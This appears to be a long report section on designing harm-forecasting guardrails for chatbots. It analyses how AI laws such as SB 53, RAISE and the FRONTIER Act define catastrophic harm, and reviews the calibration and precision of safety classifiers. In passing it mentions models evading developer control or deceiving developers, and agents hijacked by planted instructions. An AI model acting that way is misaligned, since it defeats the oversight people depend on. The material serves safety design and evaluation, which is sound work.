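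Take a group that has a 1% chance of carrying out a chemical attack within five years, whatever the chatbot does. With the group's present methods, suppose that one such attack in 100 would kill at least 100 people. Then suppose that an answer about spreading the chemical more effectively would raise this to one in two. (All these numbers are invented.)

| H: within five years, the group... | Probability if the system abstains | Probability if it answers | Rise in log-odds |
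|---|---|---|---|
| uses a chemical weapon | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| kills at least 100 people with a chemical weapon | 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.9 |

The guardrail releases the answer if H is the prohibited act, because the group was just as likely to attack without it, but withholds it at any sensible threshold if H is the death toll. Suppose a different answer would help someone write a convincing hoax letter, raising the chance of a chemical threat from 20% to 40%. If H included threats, as the statutes do, its log-odds would rise by 0.98, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would refuse, even though the hoax would not poison anyone. It might frighten people and waste police time.

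An H that adapts weapons law to mass casualties might read:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, one or more people in Canada expose others to a toxic chemical in order to harm them, and at least 100 of those exposed die as a result.

"Toxic chemical" can keep its treaty definition, because although that definition covers kitchen detergent, detergent is very unlikely to kill 100 people. Dropping the word "weapon" avoids the argument about what an ordinary speaker would call one. Bond's conduct would not count. The pharmacist would get an answer about antidotes, which is consistent with the statute, since it expressly permits protection against toxic chemicals.

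This wording still covers only deliberate poisoning, so it leaves out the drowned town and a chemical plant that explodes because its managers ignored a warning. Biological accidents could be worse. A scientist who makes a virus more contagious while working on a vaccine has a peaceful purpose, so the virus could escape and kill a million people without anyone having possessed a biological weapon. A designer who wants the guardrail to consider those deaths has to define H by the deaths, whether or not anyone intended them.

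## AI safety laws and company frameworks define harm by the size of the damage

Some recent AI laws include a number of deaths in their definition of harm. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train AI models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires the largest of these companies to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", and all of them to report serious incidents to the state. The definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines which dangers companies have to assess and disclose, because the law doesn't ban any model.

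### SB 53 clause by clause

The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence with five parts:

- There is a "foreseeable and material risk" of the harm. The law gives no percentage for this.
- A developer's work on a model, or its use or release of one, "will materially contribute" to the harm. The model doesn't have to be the main cause, and the law doesn't define "materially".
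- The harm has a minimum size. Either more than 50 people die or are badly hurt, or property worth over $1 billion is damaged or lost.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, a model does one of three things. It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

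The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

The harm must be large enough and must also come about in one of the three listed ways. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these two requirements as alternatives, which would make any model that escaped its developer's control a catastrophic risk even if it couldn't hurt anyone.

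The list of routes leaves out some large harms. If a hacker uses a chatbot's advice to shut down a power grid and 200 people die, the incident seems to fit none of the three routes, because the hacker was in charge throughout and did not use a CBRN weapon.

### From 100 people to 50

In July 2025, an earlier version of the bill covered harm to more than 100 people from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that month. That version also covered models that merely assist in a cyberattack. By September, the threshold was 50 people, and the bill no longer included the wording about schemes and assistance.

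The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), presents the amendments as narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns. It gives no reason for the lower number, which on its own broadens the definition. A single attack that killed 70 people would count under the enacted law but not under the July text. If a poisoner killed 150 people in 30 separate attacks, the deaths would probably count only under the July text.

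### New York and Congress

In 2025, New York's legislature passed its own bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act*, or RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2025). It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's model. A separate rule banned companies from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill thus defined harm as an event and used probability only in the deployment rule. The guardrail separates the two in the same way: H is the event, and a threshold sets how much risk is too much.

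New York soon replaced this definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, having already agreed on changes with the legislature, but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies California's definition almost word for word, including the 50-person threshold and the exclusions. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

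The main bill in the House of Representatives is also close to California's. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises the bill's definition as a foreseeable, material risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The weapons provision covers "assistance not otherwise publicly available" with a CBRN or cyber weapon, so the hacker's chatbot might count. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two committees.

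The definition would matter much more in this bill than it does in California because, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the guardrail, the bill also accounts for benefits. Its text, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), treats a company's precautions as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The June discussion draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), directed regulators to consider the "probability and magnitude" of both.

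In September, senators were negotiating a separate bill that could let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws.

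In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had written. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill uses California's thresholds but counts only harm caused by biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that evade control. Based on that description, a nerve-agent attack would not count.

### Europe and the companies

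The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that companies must always assess, including CBRN attacks or accidents, but sets no minimum death toll for any of these risks. Each company must decide how much risk it will accept and justify that decision.

The companies' frameworks mostly set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. When a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such thresholds and to review their frameworks every year, so the wording may change between versions. The table uses the three companies' 2025 versions.

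| Text | Size of harm | Link to the AI | Weapons wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Materially contributes | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon |
| RAISE as first passed | 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | Caused or materially enabled | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon |
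| FRONTIER Act (summary) | 50 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | Materially contributes | Non-public assistance with a CBRN or cyber weapon |
| EU Code of Practice | No number | Makes an attack easier or its impact greater | CBRN attacks or accidents |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Novices create known biological or chemical threats |
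| Anthropic, May 2025 | No number in the weapons threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Making or obtaining CBRN weapons, and deploying them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe" scale, no number | Uplift to people with low to medium resources | CBRN scenarios |

A capability threshold can't serve as H. A model's ability to guide a novice in making a nerve agent is the same whether or not it answers a given question, so the difference between answering and abstaining would always be zero. Companies also lack an agreed way to measure these capabilities, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out in comments on another policy framework.

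### Why lawmakers chose a number

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains SB 53's choice of routes to harm more fully than its choice of damage threshold. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Newsom convened experts who advised lawmakers to focus on risks beyond those that society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee argues that each route in SB 53 involves something that used to require an expert. For example, a search engine can point someone to articles about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the information in them and guide the person through making a pathogen.

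The threshold excludes ordinary crime. Without it, an AI agent that stole $20 from one bank account would fall under the second route, and companies would have to write about petty theft as well as pandemics. Carol Anne Bond's chemicals, which burned one thumb, would fall far below the threshold. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophes rather than more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

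A numeric threshold is also easier to apply than a word like "severe". The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the framework it reviewed makes evaluations, whistleblowing and liability depend on "severe risk" without defining the term. SB 53 has a numeric threshold but still uses vague terms alongside it. Business groups told the California committee that the test in its whistleblower section, a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, was inherently subjective.

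### Is the number arbitrary?

An event that caused 49 deaths and $999 million in damage would fall below Anthropic's thresholds, as TechSpot jokingly pointed out. The cutoff is arbitrary, since one more death doesn't change the kind of harm, and OpenAI's figure is dozens of times higher.

The exact damage threshold often matters less for a guardrail than this suggests. Suppose the chance of an attack that harms more than 50 people is one in 10,000, and the chance of one that harms more than 1,000 is one in a million. An answer that doubles the number of capable attackers, without making any of them more skilled, doubles both chances, so the log-odds rise by about 0.69 with either threshold.

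The choice of threshold does matter if the answer changes how many people an attack would harm. An answer that raised the likely number of victims from 20 to 45 would have no effect on an H with a threshold of 50. A designer could run the comparison at several thresholds and refuse if any result rose too far, but this would take more computation and create more chances to refuse by mistake.

The "single incident" requirement leaves a larger gap. If a chatbot helped 1,000 people each poison one relative, the deaths would total 20 times SB 53's threshold, but no single incident would come close. The July wording would not cover these deaths either, because the poisoners had no common scheme. Lawmakers may have wanted to restrict the law to sudden disasters. A guardrail's designer could instead count all poisoning deaths in a year, but that total would already be so large that one answer would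 barely change it, so the designer would need a separate limit on many small harms.

The most worrying objection for a forecaster is that nobody can check the estimates. Suppose a predictor gives a 0.1% chance per year of an attack above the threshold, and the true chance is 1%. Ten years without an attack would be 99% likely at the predicted rate and 90% likely at the true rate, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence of the tenfold error. At the true rate, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one attack.

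Smaller events could provide some evidence sooner. SB 53 makes companies report "critical safety incidents", which include a single injury caused by a model that escapes control, and some cases where a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident in the FRONTIER Act need no harm at all, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A predictor could forecast the number of these reports, and its calibration could be checked within a year or two. But California will publish only anonymised totals, and skill at predicting escapes may not carry over to predicting chemical attacks.

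### Why a risk cannot serve as the event

SB 53 comes closer to naming an outcome than the usage policies, taxonomies, lists and most weapons statutes do, but it defines a risk of that outcome. If a designer copied the definition into H, the predictor would estimate the probability that a risk exists instead of the probability of the outcome, which can lead to the wrong refusals.

A risk might count as "material" if the chance of harm is at least 1% over five years. Suppose one answer would raise the chance of a mass poisoning from 0.9% to 1.1%, and another would raise it from 2% to 50%. If H is "there is a material risk of a mass poisoning", the first answer changes H from false to true, so the guardrail refuses it. H is already true before the second answer and stays true, so the guardrail releases that one. If H is the poisoning itself, the first answer raises the log-odds by 0.20 and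 the second raises them by 3.9, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 sensibly releases the first and refuses the second.

### Extracting the event

For chemical weapons, a designer could get from SB 53's definition to a usable H in five steps.

1. Delete "a foreseeable and material risk that". The guardrail's threshold now decides how much risk is too much.
2. Delete the developer and the model. SB 53 regulates only very large models, and the business groups that opposed it pointed out that small companies can build dangerous ones too. A victim is just as dead either way. What remains is an incident with a CBRN weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property.
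3. Separate the kinds of harm. Deaths and money need their own events, and so does each type of weapon, because a common harm in the same H can hide a change in a rare one.
4. Decide what to do with the exclusions. The one for public information can go, since an answer that anyone could find elsewhere hardly changes the probability. The one for the federal government is a political choice that the designer has to make openly.
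5. Add dates and a place, and replace "weapon" and "single incident" with something an investigator could check.

The result might read:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, someone in California releases a toxic chemical to harm people, and that one release kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

Hospitals and police would soon know whether this is true or false, although "serious injury" still needs a test, such as an overnight hospital stay. The pharmacist's question about antidotes would get an answer.

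The phrase "in order to harm people" states an intent that SB 53 leaves implicit. The law's weapons provision doesn't mention intent, but the word "weapon" implies a hostile purpose, so a laboratory accident would probably fall outside it. The EU Code covers accidents as well as attacks. A designer who also wants to cover accidents would need a second H without the intent.

### What becomes of "materially contribute"

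The extracted event omits the AI's contribution because the guardrail measures that contribution by comparing answering with abstaining. A numerical threshold replaces the word "materially". With a threshold of 0.5, an answer contributes materially if it multiplies the odds of the event by at least 1.65, the exponential of 0.5.

That test differs from the legal one. If a poisoner copies a method from a chatbot but would otherwise have copied it from a textbook, an investigator could reasonably say that the chatbot contributed to the attack, even though the comparison shows no increase. The original RAISE Act had a narrower test for harm inflicted by another person, whose conduct had to be foreseeable as "a probable consequence" of what the developer did. Any sensible guardrail would refuse to give an answer that raised the chance of a massacre from one in a million to one in a thousand, even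 though the massacre would still not be probable.

The law also covers everything a developer does with a model, while the 0.5 threshold applies to one answer. The law's closer equivalent is therefore A_safe, the guardrail's limit on the whole run of answers.

SB 53's exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, and that limit is worth restoring. It prevents a company from excusing a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. A plain comparison of answering with refusing allows that excuse. If five chatbots would all explain how to disperse a nerve agent, each guardrail would calculate that refusing changes almost nothing, and all five would answer. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoided this by measuring help against the tools available in 2021. A designer could get a similar effect by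 having the predictor calculate both sides of the comparison as if every other AI system had refused, although the guardrail would then sometimes withhold an answer that the user could get elsewhere in seconds.

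## Whether a classifier's score can stand in for a probability of harm

A designer who has settled on an H still needs to estimate its probability. Safety classifiers already give every text they read a score between 0 and 1. The objection to using this score is that it estimates which label a text deserves, whereas the guardrail needs an estimate of what releasing the text would cause. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur et al., 2025), written at a company that sells guardrails, nonetheless calls the score the "predicted harm probability".

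### The case for reusing scores

Several popular classifiers take 50 to 90 milliseconds per text on a single graphics card, according to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026). *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, a small classifier that can recheck an answer after every sentence and stop it partway through. It is about 150 times faster than a competing model that writes out its reasoning first, and slightly better at spotting harmful answers.

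Forecasting harm would be slower than running a classifier, because the rule that Bengio and colleagues propose needs two estimates of harm for each answer. To improve an estimate, the predictor may also have to average over several sets of possible explanations suggested by another model, the Explainer.

Developers can also check a classifier against thousands of labelled answers in an afternoon and correct any errors in its scores, whereas forecasts of rare catastrophes may go unchecked for centuries. Na reports that ResponseGuard's confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average, and that a simple adjustment reduced the gap to 1.5. A defender of scores could reasonably argue that relying on a rough but tested number is safer than relying on a sophisticated forecast that nobody can check.

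### A high score with a small effect

A classifier's score can differ greatly from the probability that an answer leads to harm. Suppose one answer explains a well-known way to make a poison, and another gives delivery times that happen to solve an attacker's last problem. The first could score higher even though the second is more likely to lead to harm.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score for the weapons category | 0.97 | 0.02 |
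| Chance of a mass-casualty attack if the system abstains | 1.0 in ten million | 1.0 in ten million |
| Chance if it answers | 1.2 in ten million | 5.0 in ten million |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| Decision with a threshold of 0.5 on the score | Withhold | Release |
| Decision with a threshold of 0.5 on the rise in log-odds | Release | Withhold |

Changing the thresholds doesn't reconcile the two methods. A very cautious designer could set the log-odds threshold at 0.1 and withhold both answers. To withhold B with the classifier, the designer would need a cut-off below 0.02, which would also block a huge number of harmless answers.

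Putting the score into the guardrail's formula is worse. If the classifier scores answer A at 0.97 and an abstention at 0.01, the formula gives a log-odds increase of 8.1. This implies that the answer multiplied the odds of an attack by about 3,200, when it actually raised them by 20%.

Rescaling the scores can't fix this either. Suppose two answers both score 0.97, but one repeats information from a library book and the other corrects a mistake that has made every previous attacker fail. Any formula that converts scores into probabilities has to give both answers the same probability. The answers differ in how much they add to what attackers already know, and the classifier has no information about that.

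Recipes for weapons probably look dangerous in most cases, so cases like B should be rare among them. Dangerous answers are less likely to look dangerous when the danger depends on the surroundings. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested classifiers on robot instructions that imply physical harm without stating it. When the thresholds were set so that each classifier wrongly flagged only one or two of 71 harmless instructions, each classifier missed between 50% and 90% of the implied-harm cases. When seven false alarms were allowed, each still missed between 13% and 62%.

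A classifier can also do much worse when it is tested on different rules from the ones it was trained on. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a test that uses planted instructions to hijack an AI agent, it flagged only 54%, with about the same rate of false alarms. Llama Guard was trained on rules about harmful content, and hijacking an agent breaks different rules.

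### What happens when attacks are rare

Even a designer who accepts that the score isn't a probability of harm would have difficulty using it to find malicious users, because there are so few of them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten queries in a million come from people planning an attack, and that a classifier flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It will catch nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent queries, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct. This classifier is a much better detector than the earlier filter on the names of listed agents, but it has the same problem.

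The invented error rates are close to those of the best classifiers in tests. In *Harmful Intent*, WildGuard caught at least 97.5% of harmful prompts when set to flag 1% of harmless ones. Google's ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% when the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous.

Even at less extreme base rates, many flags are false alarms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) estimates that about 8% of real queries to language models are malicious in some way. If a detector catches 90% of those and passes 90% of the others, only 44% of its flags are right. Queries from people planning mass murder must be a tiny fraction of that 8%.

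*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless case about 88% of the time. If 2% of cases are attacks, only one in 13 of its alerts is correct, and if 0.1% are attacks, only one in 250 is correct.

The share of alerts that are right also depends on what the harmless cases look like. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of that detector's alerts were right when the harmless cases were all plainly benign, but only 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. A weapons guardrail would face many harmless cases that resemble attacks, since students, novelists and hospital pharmacists all ask about nerve agents.

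Many false alarms may be acceptable if each one does little harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of calling a customer back before a large transfer, which is a small nuisance compared with losing the money. In the example above, a chatbot that refused every flagged query would turn away 10,000 innocent people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the answers would have helped the ten attackers, which the flags don't measure.

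### Whether scores are calibrated even for labels

The case for reusing scores depends partly on whether they are calibrated as probabilities of a label, so that people have labelled about 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 as unsafe. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the classifier's verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability it gives to whichever label it chose, and calculate

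ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of texts in bin b and N is the total. If a classifier is 95% confident about 100 texts and right about 80 of them, the gap for that bin is 15 percentage points.

The newest large comparison, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 classifiers on seven sets of prompts and answers. It also reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability of "unsafe" and the true label (1 or 0), and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower is better for all three measures. The table shows a selection of the results.

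| Classifier | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard (their own) | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 25.8% | 0.207 | 0.63 |

A model that gave every text a 50% chance of being unsafe would have an NLL of 0.69. Llama Guard 4's NLL of 1.69 is far worse, so it must sometimes be wrong with near-total confidence. Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones, but its calibration was among the weaker, so ranking texts well doesn't guarantee usable probabilities.

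The averages also hide large differences between test sets. Llama Guard 4's ECE was 3.4% on one set and 27.1% on another, and a designer cannot know which figure will apply to future users.

LLaDA-Guard gets its better results by reversing the usual question. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. Its raw score is

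s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

Lek and colleagues convert s into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Under that assumption, a probability of 0.97 means the text is about 32 times as likely to occur among unsafe texts as among safe ones. If only one text in 1,000 is unsafe, the same evidence gives a probability of about 3%. The conversion is reasonable for a balanced test but would be badly wrong for most real traffic.

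Lek and colleagues also paired the same safe answer with a safe question and then with an unsafe one. Changing only the question raised the rate at which Qwen3Guard labeled the answer unsafe by 42 percentage points, and WildGuard's rate by 31. A score meant to rate an answer can therefore depend largely on the question. Their tests were all in English and used only two labels, so they don't show how well these models handle a policy written by a designer.

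Poor calibration is a long-standing problem. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine earlier classifiers on 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and several models were more than 90% confident in most of their verdicts. On prompts written to get round safeguards, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

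### How far recalibration helps

Na's simple adjustment was temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant to make it more or less confident. Choosing the constant requires labelled examples. Liu and colleagues chose theirs using one dataset and applied it to the others, which helped only slightly. For Llama Guard 3, the average expected calibration error fell from 24.0% to 22.0% on answers and stayed at 16.1% on questions.

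Another method measures a classifier's bias by giving it a blank input, then corrects for whatever it predicts. This helped most of the models on questions but raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%, and no method worked in every case.

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, found a similar limit in seven general-purpose models that read both images and text. They asked each model to classify the same inputs using 15 rewordings of the same instruction. The probability of "unsafe" for a single input typically had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the rewordings. For an instruction of middling quality, the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points.

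Choosing the best instruction and recalibrating its scores with labelled examples reduced the average ECE to 4.2% on new examples from the same benchmark, but the error was 13.3% on a different benchmark. Averaging the scores from all 15 instructions before recalibrating gave errors of 4.9% on the same benchmark and 9.7% on the different one. Averaging therefore helped somewhat when the data changed, but it took 15 times as much computation. These results come from ordinary models following instructions, and a dedicated classifier's calibration may vary less between benchmarks.

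Na's 1.5% is therefore a realistic target when the labelled examples resemble the queries the system will receive. Developers have very few weapons questions from real attackers, so their labelled examples are unlikely to resemble those questions.

The labels also contain errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reviews 1,420 apparent mistakes by the HaloGuard classifier and reports that, where the classifier had passed a text labelled harmful, the label was wrong 77% of the time. The developers were judging their own product, but if that figure is even roughly right, calibrating a classifier to those labels would make its scores overstate danger.

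All of these studies compare scores with labels, so connecting a score with harm would require a different kind of experiment. Researchers could give one group of volunteers high-scoring answers and another group only a search engine, then measure how far each got with a safe stand-in for a weapons task. If the answers with higher scores helped more, the scores would contain some information about harm. A designer would still have to estimate how many people want to attack and how often they succeed.

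### Llama Guard on Polish prompts

In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran seven classifiers at their default thresholds on 3,000 random prompts that people had sent to Polish language models, which gives an idea of how the classifiers perform outside a benchmark. Two annotators judged every prompt that any classifier had flagged, and a third settled disagreements. They applied each classifier's own categories separately, so no classifier was penalized for missing content it wasn't built to detect.

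The smallest Llama Guard 3 model, with one billion parameters, flagged 17.9% of the prompts, but only 42 of its 537 flags were correct, a precision of 7.82%. The larger 8B version had a precision of 13.62%. Bielik Guard, the researchers' own small classifier, flagged 2.83% of the prompts with a precision of 77.65%.

Rarity explains only part of the Llama Guard result. The 1B model's 495 false alarms were 16.5% of all prompts. If it had correctly flagged the same 42 prompts with only 30 false alarms (1% of all prompts), its precision would have been 58%. Wróbel and colleagues conclude that the model is poorly calibrated for Polish, which seems right, although a higher threshold might have removed many of the false alarms.

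The team that built the winning model also ran the study. They labelled only flagged prompts, so nobody knows how many harmful prompts each classifier missed, and a model could get a high precision by flagging very little. The classifiers also use different categories. Bielik Guard, for example, has a category for vulgar language but no separate one for weapons. The 7.82% is good evidence about false alarms from one small model in one language, but it can't be used as a general error rate for Llama Guard.

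### Using the score as evidence

A classifier's score can still be useful to a forecaster. Bengio and colleagues let the results of computations enter the predictor's data as facts instead of claims. A designer could therefore add "Llama Guard gave this question a score of 0.97" to the context. The predictor would then have to learn how often questions with such scores come from people who mean harm, without assuming that this question is dangerous.

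*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a simpler version for ordinary chatbots. This version adds a classifier's label and explanation to the chatbot's prompt as a warning and leaves the response to the chatbot, instead of automatically blocking the question.

A classifier's labels deserve less weight the more often they are wrong. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) applies this idea to records of incidents involving language models. In 323 hand checks, all of security incidents, the classifier's precision was 93% for some categories and 13% for the worst. The paper's statistical model uses these figures to correct the incident counts and widen their uncertainty. No incidents in the other group, labelled "ai-harm", were checked, so the model starts by treating every possible precision for that group as equally likely. A predictor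 should be similarly unsure about a classifier that nobody has tested on weapons questions.

The earlier classifier, which catches 99% of malicious queries and wrongly flags 1% of others, shows how a flag could change the guardrail's decision. Its flag raises the chance that a user is planning an attack from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. Suppose that a user planning an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding without the answer and a 2% chance with it, and that the chance of an attack by anyone else is one in a million.

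| | Without the flag | With the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user is planning an attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of an attack if the system abstains | 1.1 in a million | 11 in a million |
| Chance of an attack if it answers | 1.2 in a million | 21 in a million |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.09 | 0.65 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the answer only if the classifier flagged the user. The flag is useful here, even though 999 out of 1,000 flagged users are innocent, because the forecast combines it with an estimate of what the answer would do.

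In the example with a million queries, using the score as a first filter would cut the number of forecasts from a million to about 10,000. A false alarm would waste only some computing time, so the designer can set a much lower cut-off than in a system that refuses every flagged query. Flagging 10% of harmless queries would still avoid about 90% of the forecasts and should catch more of the dangerous ones. The designer could send a random sample of unflagged queries to the predictor to find out how often the filter still misses dangerous questions like the one about delivery times.

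The pharmacist's question about nerve-agent antidotes might well score high and go to the predictor. But the answer would barely help an attacker, so the guardrail would release it whether or not the question was flagged.

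## Whether different readers apply the same definition in the same way

The calibration studies treated each label as the right answer, even though the people or other models that assign labels don't always agree. A forecast of harm has the same problem when somebody has to decide whether the harm happened.

Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 10% to each of 200 statements about chemical weapons. A year later, one careful reader of the definition counts 20 of them as true, so the predictor looks perfectly calibrated. Another reader counts 36 because she includes cases like Carol Anne Bond's, so by her count the probability should have been 18%. If neither reader has misread the definition, the probability had no single right value, and nobody can test the forecast until someone chooses a reading.

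### Measuring agreement

Two readers can agree often by luck if nearly every case gets the same label. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own overall rate of "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

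Say two people label the same 100 answers.

| | Second reader: unsafe | Second reader: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| First reader: safe | 5 | 85 |

The two readers agree on 90 of the 100 answers. Each calls 10% of the answers unsafe, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Kappa seems fairer than the 90% agreement rate, since the readers agree on only 5 of the 15 answers that either of them called unsafe. If each had called half the answers unsafe and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80.

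Researchers usually call values around 0.5 moderate and around 0.7 substantial. Some use Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale and allows more than two readers, or Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when most items get the same label. Values from different measures aren't directly comparable.

### When readers have different rules

Some readers disagree because they are applying different definitions. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), safety datasets and classifiers often follow conflicting policies. For example, the violence category in the team's own classifier, Qwen3Guard, covers "depictions of violence" as well as instructions for making weapons, whereas AILuminate accepts descriptions of violent crimes. A vivid account of a gas attack could therefore violate Qwen3Guard's policy but not AILuminate's.

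The team responded by adding a third label, "controversial", for content that is harmful only in some contexts or under some policies. A developer can treat such content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The F1 scores of the largest Qwen3Guard model on three sets of prompts show how much this choice matters.

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4% | 76.0% |
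| ToxicChat | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8% | 81.3% |

Qwen3Guard's reported average over seven English prompt sets is 90.0%, the highest in the comparison, but that figure uses whichever mode did better on each set. Either mode alone averages about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of a rival called PolyGuard. Qwen3Guard's lead therefore depends on knowing in advance whose rules each test follows.

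The "controversial" label is also less informative than it sounds, because people didn't choose most of the examples. The Qwen Team split its training data in half and, by varying the proportion of safe examples, trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half. It then ran each pair on the other half and marked a text as controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. This method finds texts near a classifier's decision boundary, which may not be the ones that people argue about.

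Translating between taxonomies can also erase distinctions. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LIONGUARD 2*, describe a classifier that the Singapore government uses, which has six categories of harm. To compare it with other systems, they had to match each system's categories to these six. None of the six is for weapons, so they matched both Llama Guard's indiscriminate weapons category and its violent crimes category to the same combination of violence and illegal misconduct. The translated categories therefore don't distinguish a recipe for nerve gas from a plan for a mugging.

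Scores varied widely by category. On a Singaporean test set, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 50.1% for discriminatory statements but 3.0% for insults. Its closest category to insults is defamation, which doesn't cover calling someone an idiot, so the 3.0% mostly reflects the difference between the test set's definitions and the model's. Its F1 for violence was 25.6% on that set and 94.7% on another, which consisted entirely of unsafe prompts.

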